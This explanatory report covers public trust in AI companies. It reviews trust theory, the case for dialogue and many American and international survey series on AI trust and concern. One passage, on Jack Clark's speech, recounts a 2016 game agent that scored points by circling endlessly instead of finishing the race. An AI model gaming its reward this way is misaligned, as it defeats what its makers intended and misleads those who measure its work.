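# Public trust in AI companies and the case for dialogue as a remedy

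## What trust in AI means and why dialogue is proposed as a remedy

Public trust in artificial intelligence (AI) is the willingness of ordinary people to rely on AI systems, and on the organizations that build and oversee them, without being able to check what happens inside either. Pollsters began to study it seriously after the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could use, in late 2022. People have since been more willing to use AI products than to trust the companies that make them. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that about half of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from a third in 2024. In the same survey, 59 percent had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

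Some AI industry leaders think the remedy for public distrust is dialogue, a two-way exchange in which an organization explains itself and listens. In their view, a company should speak openly about the dangers of its technology, ask the public what it fears and wants, and act on the answers. Whether this could work depends a good deal on what trust is and what gives people reason to trust.

### Trust and trustworthiness

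Management researchers commonly start from the definition in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995). It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that this party will do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control that party. If an employee cooperates with a colleague only because a manager would punish the colleague for cheating, the cooperation involves no trust, because the employee runs almost no risk. Predictability is not enough either. A boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, but employees won't make themselves vulnerable by bringing it.

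Mayer and colleagues reviewed earlier work and settled on three grounds on which people take the risk of trusting. Ability is competence within a particular domain. Benevolence is how much the trusted party seems to want to do the truster good, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is adherence to principles that the truster finds acceptable, and people judge it partly by whether deeds match words. A firm that consistently pursued profit at any cost would still fail on integrity unless the truster accepted that principle. The grounds can vary independently, and a perceived lack of any one of them can undermine trust. For example, people may withhold trust from a company that excels at building AI models and is scrupulous in what it publishes about them, because they see no sign that it cares what happens to their jobs.

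Mayer and colleagues' theory concerned one person's trust in another inside an organization, so applying it to the public's trust in a distant corporation requires some care. They proposed that integrity matters most early in a relationship, when the truster has only reputation to go by, and that benevolence matters more as the parties interact and learn each other's intentions. Dialogue might provide that interaction, but only for the people who take part, and a company with hundreds of millions of users will meet very few of them.

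The British philosopher Onora O'Neill distinguishes trust from trustworthiness, which means deserving trust whether or not anyone gives it. In her talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she called the wish for more trust a stupid aim, since the people who put their savings with the fraudster Bernard Madoff had too much of it. A sensible aim is to trust only the trustworthy, which means judging whether someone is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand. Nobody can rebuild trust directly, because other people give it. An organization can only be trustworthy and offer evidence that others can use. O'Neill's example is a shop that takes back socks without asking questions, which makes it vulnerable to its customers and gives them good reason to trust it.

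O'Neill's list leaves out benevolence, and a company could be competent, honest and reliable while caring only about its own interests. AI companies make decisions that affect people who never chose to deal with them, so a fuller definition of trustworthiness as competence, honesty and regard for the interests of others suits them better.

O'Neill is also skeptical of polls, because people asked whether they trust teachers ought to reply "To do what?", and questionnaires seldom let them. *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, from her BBC Reith Lectures (O'Neill, 2002), adds that people often say they distrust institutions they still rely on, and argues that where they are free to opt out, their actions are a better guide than their words. Chatbot use seems to offer a limited test of this kind, since nobody has to use one. Among American adults who did not use chatbots, 45 percent gave doubts about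 accuracy as a major reason and 54 percent gave worries about their personal information. But asking a chatbot for a recipe shows only that a person trusts it with recipes. People cannot opt out of what AI may do to the labor market or to elections, and O'Neill concedes that in such cases what people say is the only evidence of mistrust.

### Technology, companies and regulators

Describing trust in AI requires saying who or what is trusted, as well as answering O'Neill's question, "to do what?" Trust in AI technology is the expectation that AI systems will work well and safely. Trust in AI companies is the expectation that they will act honestly and in the public's interest. Trust in regulators is the expectation that governments can control both and will try to. One person can have different levels of each. A nurse might rely on a chatbot to draft a letter, doubt that its maker would admit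 to a leak of patients' data, and have no faith that a government agency would notice the leak.

Trust in the technology itself also divides along the lines that Mayer and his coauthors drew. University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), a study the consulting firm helped fund, surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries. It found that 65 percent believed AI systems have the technical ability to give accurate output and a helpful service, while 52 percent believed they are safe and ethically sound. In Finland, half thought the systems helpful and only a third thought them safe and secure. Acceptance, the willingness to use a technology or to let it spread, differs from trust. Across the 47 countries, 46 percent were willing to trust AI systems, while 72 percent accepted their use at least moderately. The two were correlated (0.70), but many people evidently accept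 AI without trusting it.

Confidence in companies and confidence in regulators can also differ. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), which gives the full results of the American survey, found that only 8 percent of respondents had a great deal or quite a bit of confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 5 percent had that much in the government to regulate it effectively. Party affiliation explains some of the difference in how confidence has changed. Gottfried and colleagues report that between 2024 and 2026, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government on AI rose from 54 to 74 percent, while the share of Republicans fell from 70 to 61 percent. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican during that period. A company that hopes to gain credibility from a regulator is therefore relying on an institution whose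 own credibility changes with elections.

Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, measured all three kinds of trust in a 2023 sample of 1,099 American adults. People who trusted the companies tended to trust the technology as well (a correlation of 0.67). With the other kinds of trust held constant, each standard deviation of extra trust in government was associated with 0.23 standard deviations more support for slowing AI development, while the same increase in trust in companies was associated with 0.27 less, and in the technology with 0.37 less. The result for government needs some caution because two of the three questions behind it concern whether governments have the power to regulate AI, which is closer to perceived ability than to trust. Without the statistical adjustment, the measure also had almost no relation to support for a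 slowdown. A single survey cannot show whether trust shapes views on regulation or the other way round.

Trust in one object also does not reliably transfer to another. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) reports that Danes have high trust in their public institutions but only moderate trust in AI. *Conditional Values* (2026) describes the reverse possibility, that people who regard existing institutions as corrupt or biased may welcome machines as a cleaner alternative. A product's popularity is therefore weak evidence that people trust the company that makes it, and a company trying to win trust should specify what it wants people to trust.

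### From the deficit model to dialogue

The older remedy for distrust of a technology was information. The reasoning was that people distrust a technology because they know too little about it, and that explaining it will remove the distrust. Critics named this view the deficit model. Nerlich (2017) reread the 1985 British report usually blamed for the idea and found nothing in it that denigrated the public. In 1988, social scientists published one of the earliest articles to discuss the model.

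The model has some support. In the 47-country study, people who knew more about AI were also more trusting and more accepting of it. But people who like AI are presumably readier to learn about it, so trust may lead to knowledge rather than the other way around. When the researchers modeled several influences on trust together, the strongest was institutional, meaning whether people thought current laws and safeguards were adequate and had confidence in the organizations that develop and use AI. Knowledge had a separate but weaker influence. A person who understands how a chatbot works may still ask who profits from it and who is accountable for its mistakes.

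O'Neill objects to information as a cure for a different reason. Openness removes secrecy, she argued, but the main threat to trust is deception, and a flood of documents can leave people more confused. People place trust well when they can trace a claim to its source, question that source and run some checks. This suggests that conversation is better than publication, but not enough on its own, because people must also be able to check what they are told.

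Dialogue was meant to replace the deficit model. In Britain this shift came around 2000, when a House of Lords committee called for dialogue in response to public mistrust of science, hoping in part that people would accept decisions more readily. Wynne (2006), a sociologist and an early critic of the deficit model, argued that scientific and policy institutions had left their own culture out of the discussion as a possible cause of the mistrust. An organization that uses dialogue to correct the public's distrust is still following the deficit model, with a lack of trust in place of a lack of knowledge. Stilgoe, Lock and Wilsdon (2014) looked back over two decades of such work in *Why should we promote public engagement with science?* and judged engagement necessary but insufficient for opening up science and its governance.

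Much depends on how much influence an organization gives the public. At the lowest level it only informs people, as Anthropic, the American company that makes the chatbot Claude, did in 2025 when it released a model with a "system card", a document reporting how the model behaved in tests. In a consultation, the organizer gathers people's views but keeps every decision. Anthropic's 2026 dialogues with religious and other groups roughly fit this category, as do most deliberative forums, in which a recruited sample of the public gets balanced information, discusses it in small groups and answers the same questions before and after. The organizer of such a forum remains free to ignore the answers. When an organization shares decisions, people outside it can change or block what it does. Hollywood's screenwriters gained this kind of power through their union's 2023 contract, which barred studios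 from requiring a writer to use AI software. Critics use the term "participation-washing" for engagement that lends a company legitimacy but gives the public no influence.

### The industry's case

The fullest statement of the case from inside a leading company is *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), a speech by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and former technology journalist. He gave it at a conference in Berkeley, California, and published it in his newsletter, Import AI. Most of the speech is about risk. Clark called advanced AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", said that he was "deeply afraid", and warned that AI systems were beginning to help build their successors. He also recalled a 2016 experiment at OpenAI, his former employer, in which an AI system trained to steer a boat in a racing game learned to circle endlessly,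 setting the boat on fire, because this scored more points than finishing the race.

These are all examples of candor, which here means a company or its leaders openly stating risks and unflattering facts about their own technology. The talk of successors is a risk warning, since it concerns harm that may come. The boat example is a disclosure of failure because something had already gone wrong, though admitting to a nine-year-old failure in a video game does a company very little harm.

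Clark then described the nightmare of a relative of his wife, a schoolteacher, who dreamed of being stuck in traffic behind a robot car and screaming at it, helpless. He took such dreams to be common, and told an audience of insiders to spend less time convincing people of their own theories of how AI might go wrong and more time listening to labor groups, social groups and religious leaders. He said the rest of the world would want and deserved "a vote over this". But he proposed that the industry tell many more people what worries it, ask how they feel, and "compose some policy solution out of it". This is consultation rather than a vote, because the industry would still write the policy. Elsewhere he went further, saying that people anxious about jobs, children's safety or misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend) should force the companies to share data on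 those things. A rule requiring this would make the companies vulnerable, like O'Neill's sock shop, to the people whose trust they want, but it would bind them only once someone passed it.

The speech contains both of the older remedies. Clark sounds like an educator correcting a public error when he wants the world to see AI systems "as they are", but he drops the deficit model altogether when he says "Generally, people know what's going on". He never promises that listening will make people trust Anthropic. His stated aim is to have better policy ready before a crisis.

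*Guidance for Business Leaders*, published by Partnership on AI, a nonprofit founded by large technology companies, states the promise about trust more plainly. It tells executives that the financial gains from AI will be limited if the public sees the products as harmful, and that people involved in development can form a loyalty to the company that "can drive broader adoption". It recommends consultation, collaboration and co-creation throughout development, with pay for participants, and estimates the cost at hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also acknowledges that engagement is not a complete solution and that companies seldom share examples of success. Adoption is also a form of acceptance, and a company could gain it without becoming more trusted.

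Stripped of its rhetoric, the case for dialogue as a cure for distrust rests on three claims, and each is open to testing.

The evidence on whether trust has fallen is mixed. Gallup (2026) reports a decline in Americans' trust in businesses to use AI responsibly, but in the Pew surveys the share with little or no confidence in AI companies was 59 percent in both 2024 and 2026. Testing whether trust has fallen requires asking comparable samples the same question over several years, and distinguishing trust in the technology from trust in AI companies or in business generally. If trust was low from the start, there may be little to restore.

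Candor about risk can raise trust, but under Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's model it could also lower it. A leader who admits danger may gain in perceived integrity but lose in perceived ability, as Clark may have when he told his audience that the industry is growing powerful systems "that we do not fully understand". Perceived benevolence may also suffer, because a listener can fairly ask why anyone who fears a technology keeps building it. Experiments can distinguish these effects by giving randomly chosen groups different statements from a company, and they need to test risk warnings and disclosures of failure separately.

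The claim that company-led engagement can restore trust is the hardest of the three to test, because the people who join a company's forum are few, often paid, and given far more attention than the general public will get. A convincing test would compare them with similar people who did not take part, measure trust in the company as well as acceptance of its products, and repeat the measurements some months later. It would also have to record what the company changed as a result, because a rise in trust without any change would be the kind O'Neill warns against.

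## What repeated surveys show about the decline

Few pollsters have asked the same question about AI year after year, and most of their series are only two to four years old. Edelman, a public relations firm that runs a yearly survey of trust in institutions, has the longest series on AI companies. By its measure, American trust in them fell 15 points in the five years to 2024. Gallup's series on businesses that use AI starts lower, rises for two years and then loses part of the gain. In Pew's series, concern about AI rose steeply between late 2022 and the summer of 2023 and has barely moved since.

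### Trust in AI companies

Edelman asks people to rate, on a nine-point scale, how much they trust businesses in several parts of the technology industry "to do what is right". It counts the top four points as trust. In Edelman's *Insights for the Tech Sector* (2024), 35 percent of Americans trusted AI companies, down from 50 percent in 2019. Edelman reports a smaller fall worldwide, from 61 to 53 percent.

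Edelman (2024) interviewed people online between November 3 and 22, 2023, so the decline was complete less than a year after ChatGPT appeared. If the 2019 edition's interviews took place at the same time of year, the decline ran from late 2018 to late 2023, and for most of that time the public had no chatbot like ChatGPT to try. Nothing AI companies did or said in 2024 or later can have contributed to it.

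The American sample is also small. Edelman interviewed about 1,150 people in each country but put the question about AI companies to only a fifth of them, or roughly 230 Americans. With samples that size, the difference between 50 and 35 percent has a margin of error of about 9 points. The 15-point fall is well outside that margin, but a 5-point change from one year to the next would be within it, so the series is good evidence of a long decline but poor evidence of when it happened.

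Part of the decline seems to reflect falling trust in technology companies in general. Over the same five years, trust in the whole sector fell from around 70 percent to about 60 percent in the United States and Britain.

Axios' *Public trust in AI is sinking across the board* made the fall widely known. It also put trust in AI companies at 38 percent among Democrats, 25 percent among independents and 24 percent among Republicans, but these figures almost certainly come from a different question, about trust in AI as a technology. A year later, Edelman's *Trust and the Crisis of Grievance* (2025) put trust in the technology at 38 percent among Democrats (no change), 23 percent among independents (down two points) and 34 percent among Republicans (up ten), which implies exactly the same earlier figures that Axios gave for the companies.

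Edelman's later surveys do not show the steep fall continuing. In the 2025 edition, 56 percent of people across 28 countries trusted AI companies, one point more than the year before. This average is not comparable with the earlier 53 percent, which covered only 24 countries. *Trust in tech companies dropped globally* (Jones, 2026) reported in February that trust in technology companies as a whole had dropped 3 points worldwide in Edelman's newest edition. Neither report gives a newer American figure for AI companies than the well-known 35 percent, which dates from November 2023.

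Edelman's more recent American surveys show little change in trust in the technology itself. The share of Americans who trust AI was 30 percent in November 2023 and 32 percent in October 2025, according to *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025). A two-point change is well within sampling error for samples of this size.

### Trust in businesses that use AI

Gallup and Bentley University ask Americans whether they trust businesses to use AI responsibly "a lot", "some", "not much" or "not at all". In Gallup's *Trust in Businesses' Use of AI Improves Slightly* (2025), 31 percent chose "a lot" or "some", up from 21 percent in 2023, though only 3 percent chose "a lot". The combined share fell to 27 percent in Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), which is still higher than in 2023 or 2024.

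A standard error calculation can show whether a four-point drop is larger than sampling error. Gallup surveyed 3,007 adults online from May 5 to 12, 2025, and the calculation below assumes a 2026 survey of the same size. In a simple random sample, the standard error of a percentage is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the share of respondents giving a particular answer and n is the number of respondents.

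- Standard error in 2025: √(0.31 × 0.69 / 3,007) = 0.84 percentage points
- Standard error in 2026: √(0.27 × 0.73 / 3,007) = 0.81 points
- Standard error of the difference: √(0.84² + 0.81²) = 1.17 points
- Margin of error at 95 percent confidence: 1.96 × 1.17 = 2.3 points

These figures show a drop clearly larger than chance would explain, but no panel is a simple random sample. Some kinds of people answer surveys less often than others, and pollsters correct for this by giving their answers more weight, which makes the results less precise. The design effect is the factor by which weighting multiplies the variance, so the margin of error grows with the square root of the design effect.

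Without weighting, Pew's June 2026 survey of 3,488 people would have a margin of error of 1.7 points. Pew reports 1.8, which implies a design effect of about 1.2. The same design effect would widen Gallup's margin to 2.5 points, and a design effect of 2 would widen it to 3.2. Sampling error could account for the whole drop only if the design effect were above 3, which would give Gallup's 3,007 interviews the precision of fewer than 1,000 unweighted ones.

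Rounding weakens the result a little. Gallup publishes whole numbers, so the unrounded drop could be anywhere from 3 to 5 points, and a design effect of 1.7 would make a 3-point drop indistinguishable from sampling error. However, if some members of Gallup's panel answered in both years, the estimate of the change is more precise than the formula suggests. The drop is probably real, but it is small compared with the ten-point rise before it.

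The same surveys also include a question on whether AI does more harm than good, and the recent change in the answers is clearly real. The share saying more harm was 40 percent in 2023, 31 percent in 2025 and 39 percent in 2026. From 2025 to 2026, the share saying equal amounts of harm and good fell from 57 to 52 percent, and the share saying more good fell from 12 to 9 percent. The belief that AI is harmful has therefore spread quickly since 2025, but it is about as common as it was in 2023.

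### Concern about AI in daily life

Pew's longest series is about feelings. It asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives every reading since the question began:

| Dates of survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
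| November 1–7, 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 12–18, 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July 31–August 6, 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 12–18, 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 9–15, 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 22–28, 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The entire 15-point rise took place by the summer of 2023, with 14 of those points coming in the eight months after December 2022. Readings since then differ by no more than sampling error. The 2021 question had a longer introduction, which described AI as computer programs that learn tasks humans typically do, but this matters little because the December 2022 survey used the current wording and got almost the same result.

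Concern is at best indirect evidence about trust, but confidence in AI companies, which Pew has measured only since 2024, has not changed either. Both Pew series show that opinion was bad by 2024 and has stayed about as bad since.

### Trust in AI and in its brands

The newest sign of a decline comes from the polling company Morning Consult. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) shows that the share of Americans answering "do not trust at all" when asked about AI in general rose from 27 percent in August 2025 to 36 percent in May 2026. The May survey had 1,048 respondents. If the August survey was of similar size, the margin of error on the change is about 4 points, or nearly 6 with a design effect of 2, so the nine-point increase is probably real. Still, two surveys nine months apart are weak evidence of a trend.

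Morning Consult also tracks net trust in individual AI brands, which is the share of people who trust a brand "to do the right thing" minus the share who distrust it. The average for ten leading brands rose from 6.2 in January 2025 to about 12 in October, then fell to 8.5 in April 2026, still above its starting level. Seven of the ten brands lost net trust between April 2025 and April 2026, while Google's Gemini gained six points and Anthropic gained 1.4.

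These averages don't show how few people have a view. Across the nine brands for which Laughlin gives full answers, 25 percent of adults on average trusted the brand, 17 percent distrusted it and 58 percent had no opinion. For Anthropic, 73 percent had no opinion. A company in that position has little public trust to lose, and its score can swing widely as people form a first impression of it.

### Why the series disagree

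Set side by side, the American series look like this:

| Series | First reading | Latest reading | In between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edelman: trust AI companies | 50% (2019) | 35% (November 2023) | |
| Edelman: trust AI technology | 30% (November 2023) | 32% (October 2025) | |
| Pew: little or no confidence in companies on AI | 59% (2024) | 59% (2026) | |
| Gallup: trust businesses to use AI responsibly | 21% (2023) | 27% (2026) | Peak of 31% in 2025 |
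| Gallup: AI does more harm than good | 40% (2023) | 39% (2026) | Low of 31% in 2025 |
| Pew Research Center: more concerned than excited | 37% (2021) | 52% (2026) | 52% already in 2023 |
| Laughlin: do not trust AI at all | 27% (August 2025) | 36% (May 2026) | |
| Laughlin: average net trust in AI brands | +6.2 (January 2025) | +8.5 (April 2026) | Peak near +12 in October 2025 |

Much of the disagreement between the surveys comes from asking about trust in different things. Someone answering Gallup may think of a bank, an employer or a supermarket that has started using AI, and may have come to trust those businesses more between 2023 and 2025 without trusting OpenAI any more. Edelman's company question is about the AI industry itself, and Pew's question about daily life isn't about any organization.

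The baseline matters about as much. Pew's data suggest that the largest change in mood came around the first half of 2023. Gallup's series begins in 2023, so it may have missed that change and recorded only the partial recovery that followed. Edelman's company series covers the period before the change, and Morning Consult's brand series starts two years after it. Depending on the survey question, the claim that trust in AI has fallen can be true when measured from 2019 or October 2025 and false when measured from 2023.

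Question wording affects the level of trust more than the trend, but the effect can be very large. For example, Stanford HAI's yearly *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a spring 2025 Pew survey in which 44 percent of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI effectively, and an Ipsos survey from about the same time in which 31 percent trusted it to do so responsibly. When Pew offered a scale of confidence in February 2026, only 5 percent picked one of the top two steps. Some of that gap may be a real loss of confidence over the year, but most of it surely comes from the change in answer options. Edelman's nine-point scale also affects the level, because people who pick the midpoint do not count as trusting. When 35 percent trust AI companies, the other 65 percent include many who are neutral.

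For this reason, a change within one survey series deserves more weight than a difference between two. Edelman's 35 percent and Gallup's 31 percent from 2025 come from different questions, so comparing them does not show how trust changed over time.

### Age

The flat national average in Pew's concern series hides two large movements in opposite directions. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, give the share more concerned than excited in each age group:

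| Age | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

Since 2023, concern has risen by 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. Young adults used to be the least worried age group and are now more worried than people aged 50 to 64. Among young adults, 73 percent think AI will reduce the number of jobs in the country over the next 20 years, up from 61 percent in 2024.

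Gallup found the same reversal. In 2023, 30 percent of adults under 30 said AI did more harm than good, ten points below the national figure. By 2026, 47 percent said so, eight points above the national figure. Their trust in businesses on AI fell from 30 to 20 percent in the last year, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29 to 41 percent. Margins of error are wider for small subgroups. But if 450 people under 30 answered each year, the ten-point fall would exceed the margin, which would be about 8 points with a design effect of 2. Because two pollsters with separate panels agree on the direction, young Americans' turn against AI is the best-supported change in recent opinion about AI.

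Surveys disagree about whether young people trust AI the least. In Edelman's October 2025 survey, 40 percent of Americans aged 18 to 34 trusted AI, compared with 23 percent of those aged 55 and over. Morning Consult found the lowest trust in AI brands among Generation Z, born from the late 1990s on, with net trust of 4.1 compared with 17.7 for millennials, the generation before them. Edelman's youngest group combines Generation Z with many millennials, which probably explains some of the conflict. Edelman also conducted its survey before most of the decline that Gallup and Pew found in 2026.

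### Party

Democrats and Republicans have changed places on several measures. Republicans were more suspicious of AI in November 2023, when 58 percent of them rejected its growing use in Edelman's survey, compared with 45 percent of Democrats. Pew found a smaller gap in the same direction from 2021 on when it asked about concern over AI. That gap had closed by June 2025, when 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited, according to a Pew analysis reposted as *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026).

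Other repeated surveys now show Democrats trusting AI companies less than Republicans do. Net trust in AI brands among Democrats fell from above 12 in October 2025 to 7.4 in April 2026, while among Republicans it stayed near 18. The Axios Harris Poll 100, a yearly ranking of company reputations, found that the two parties viewed AI companies about the same in 2024. By 2026 Democrats had almost no favorable view of them, The Washington Times (2026) reported. John Gerzema, who heads the Harris Poll, told Axios (2026) that every AI firm in the ranking except Anthropic had shifted to the right.

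In Gallup's surveys, however, trust fell most among Republicans, from 41 percent in 2025 to 35 percent in 2026, though they were still the most trusting group. If about 1,000 Republicans answered each year, the margin of error on that change would be between 4 and 6 points, so the fall is about the smallest the survey could detect. Republicans could also have kept their trust in AI brands while losing some in the businesses that use AI on their customers and staff.

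The change of president in January 2025 is an obvious possible explanation, because Republicans' and Democrats' trust in many things changes with the party in the White House. AP-NORC (2026), a polling center run by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, asked people in 2024 and 2026 how much they trusted information from federal agencies. The share with at least moderate trust rose from 26 to 49 percent among Republicans and fell from 72 to 41 percent among Democrats. Those changes are much larger than any in the AI series. A company that tracked only its Democratic or only its Republican customers could easily mistake the effect of a change in politics for a change in their opinion of the company.

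### Countries

American opinion is unusual. Edelman's October 2025 survey asked about 1,000 people in each of five countries whether they trust AI as a technology, and in all five the share was higher than in November 2023:

| Country | November 2023 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 78% | 87% |
| Brazil | 53% | 67% |
| Germany | 33% | 39% |
| Britain | 26% | 36% |
| United States | 30% | 32% |

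The gains in Brazil, China and Britain are too big for sampling error to explain. This is the clearest case of trust in AI rising on a repeated question, including in two rich democracies where most people still do not trust the technology. The poll did not measure trust in AI companies, so it is unknown whether that rose too.

The Chinese figure needs particular caution. Between the two dates in the table, Edelman's *Insights for the Technology Sector* (2025) put it at 72 percent. That implies a fall of six points and then a rise of fifteen within about a year, which suggests that the sampling or setting of the surveys changed as well as opinion. Chinese respondents may also be careful about what they tell a pollster, and Edelman leaves its question about government leaders out of the Chinese survey. Jones attributes the high trust there to the state's tight control of information. Even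 so, the 55-point gap with the United States is far too wide to be noise. The gap was wider for AI companies than for technology companies in general, where it was around 30 points in early 2026.

Other pollsters have found a similar pattern across countries. Morning Consult measured net trust in ChatGPT in 28 countries, and scores ranged from 80.4 in Nigeria to 3.0 in Canada, with India at 72.5, the United States at 18.0 and Britain at 11.2. Between April 2025 and April 2026, the score rose by 11 points in Indonesia, 9.9 in India and 4.6 in Britain. Laughlin gives the change for 15 countries, and among these the score fell only in the United States, Canada and Australia. The American score fell by just 1.4 points, and American trust in Gemini rose.

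The French polling firm Ipsos has asked about AI products and services every year since 2022, though in a changing set of countries. In its 2025 survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, 59 percent agreed that such products have more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55 percent in 2024. From 2022 to 2025 that share rose by 12 points in Germany, 10 in France, 9 in China and 5 in Britain. Yet 52 percent said in 2025 that the products made them nervous, slightly more than a year earlier. Stanford HAI warns that online surveys can overrepresent younger, urban and better-educated people in emerging economies, and that group is the most likely to have good experiences with AI. The gap between rich and poor countries is therefore probably somewhat smaller than the surveys show.

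### Levels of trust in 2026

The latest American surveys show low trust however the question is worded. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, 24 percent of adults had a lot of or some trust in the leaders of AI companies, 29 percent had not so much, and 45 percent had none at all. Trust in AI itself was slightly higher. When YouGov (2026) asked about AI in general in mid-February, 35 percent trusted it at least a fair amount and 58 percent trusted it not much or not at all.

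Use keeps growing regardless. AP-NORC found that 11 percent of adults used chatbots daily in 2026, up from 6 percent in 2024.

More Americans distrust than trust AI companies to use AI responsibly, but some other institutions score lower. In May 2026, Morning Consult calculated net trust as the share of Americans who trusted an institution to use AI responsibly minus the share who said it could not be trusted. AI companies scored −14, compared with −18 for large technology companies, −22 for news organizations and −28 for the federal government. Their score was +11 among adults earning $100,000 or more and −22 among those earning under $50,000.

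Some of the hostility toward AI leaders appears only when people are asked about them directly. In the same survey, Morning Consult gave people a list of statements about American AI companies and let them choose the ones they agreed with. Only 12 percent agreed that the leaders are generally credible and trustworthy, and only 28 percent agreed that untrustworthy people run the companies. Most chose neither statement, whereas just 2 percent of people in Quinnipiac's poll didn't give an answer on its scale. The 74 percent who told Quinnipiac they had little or no trust probably include many people who have never given AI executives much thought and who see no reason to trust them when a pollster asks.

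## The reasons people give for distrust and the remedies they want

In November and December 2025, the polling firm YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over for Anthropic, an AI company, about what they fear from AI and what they want done about it. Anthropic (2026) published the results of the survey, one of the largest on these questions, in June 2026 as the first Anthropic Public Record. Only 15 percent of respondents trusted AI companies to decide how AI develops.

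### The Anthropic Public Record

YouGov drew 52 samples from its online panel, one for each state, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico. It aimed for about 1,000 people in most samples and 500 in the smallest, then weighted the answers to match the census. The national margin of error is 0.6 points, which implies a design effect of about 2. Figures for some states are much less precise. Only 232 people answered in Alaska, and Wyoming's margin of error is 9.1 points.

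Sampling error is a smaller concern than the choice of panel and questions. Online panels leave out people who are offline, and Anthropic, the sponsor, chose the questions. The results were still unflattering to the sponsor, since AI companies scored lowest of all the institutions listed, behind state and local government (19 percent), the federal government and international bodies (20 percent each) and independent experts (43 percent).

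The question is about authority, so it is stricter than Edelman's question about whether companies "do what is right". Someone might trust Anthropic to build a reliable chatbot and still think no private firm should decide how AI develops. But the federal government, whose job includes making such decisions, scored only five points higher.

Anthropic also listed 20 possible harms and asked people how much each one worried them on a five-point scale. Its totals include everyone who chose the second point, "somewhat worried", or higher, so they capture mild unease as well as strong worry. Job loss came first at 64 percent, followed by cognitive dependency, the fear that people will lose the ability to think for themselves (56 percent), and misinformation (52 percent).

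### Jobs

Other pollsters find that expecting job losses is even more common than worrying about them. Gallup reports that 79 percent of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next decade, up from 73 percent in 2025. In the March 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 70 percent expected fewer job opportunities, compared with 56 percent eleven months earlier. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports similar pessimism about jobs in a survey of 37 countries, along with pessimism about economic inequality.

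People worry more about the labor market than about their own jobs. Only 30 percent of employed Americans told Quinnipiac they were at least somewhat concerned about AI making their own job obsolete, though that was up from 21 percent. White-collar and blue-collar workers gave nearly the same forecast for jobs in general. In the Public Record, worry was nearly 10 points higher among people with postgraduate degrees than among people with a high school education or less.

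It is harder to establish whether this fear makes people distrust companies, but Gallup's figures allow a rough check. Between 2023 and 2025, the share of people expecting fewer jobs barely changed while trust in businesses to use AI responsibly rose ten points, so something else must have raised trust. Over the following year, job pessimism rose six points and trust fell four, as expected if this fear causes distrust. Among adults under 30, pessimism rose 13 points and trust fell 10.

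Levels of job pessimism and distrust match less well across age groups. Gallup found that 75 percent of people under 30 expected fewer jobs, compared with 84 percent of those aged 45 to 59, yet the young trust businesses less than the country as a whole does. This comparison is shaky because Quinnipiac found Generation Z the most pessimistic generation about jobs, at 81 percent.

### Motives and power

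Doubts about whom the industry serves bear more directly on trust in companies than fears about jobs, which people can have without blaming anyone in particular. These doubts concern what Mayer and colleagues call benevolence. In March, Quinnipiac asked whether the people and organizations leading AI development represent the respondent's interests. Five percent said yes, 47 percent said no and 46 percent said they did not know enough to say. Answers differed little by income, with 45 percent of those in households earning under $50,000 and 48 percent of those in households earning over $200,000 saying no. They differed more by party, with 54 percent saying no among Democrats and independents, compared with 35 percent among Republicans.

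*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Sixty-three percent called a massive concentration of wealth and power a good reason not to develop AI that matches skilled human experts. But between 59 and 64 percent said the same of each of the six risks listed, including mass unemployment and systems that improve themselves without permission. Answers this similar probably measure general unease better than they measure any particular fear.

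Political influence is another source of distrust. *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026), from the progressive polling project Navigator Research, draws on surveys in closely contested congressional districts. Voters there disliked AI companies and their leaders and thought they had too much influence on lawmakers.

### Children and privacy

Privacy is the area where Americans most expect AI to do harm. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports a June and July 2026 survey in which 1,320 adult citizens rated AI's likely effect on 13 areas of life. For personal privacy and data security, 69 percent expected a negative effect and 6 percent a positive one, a net score of −63. Children's safety online came next at −50, then employment at −46. Gottfried and colleagues similarly found that about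 seven in ten expected AI to make their personal information less secure, while 3 percent expected AI to make it more secure.

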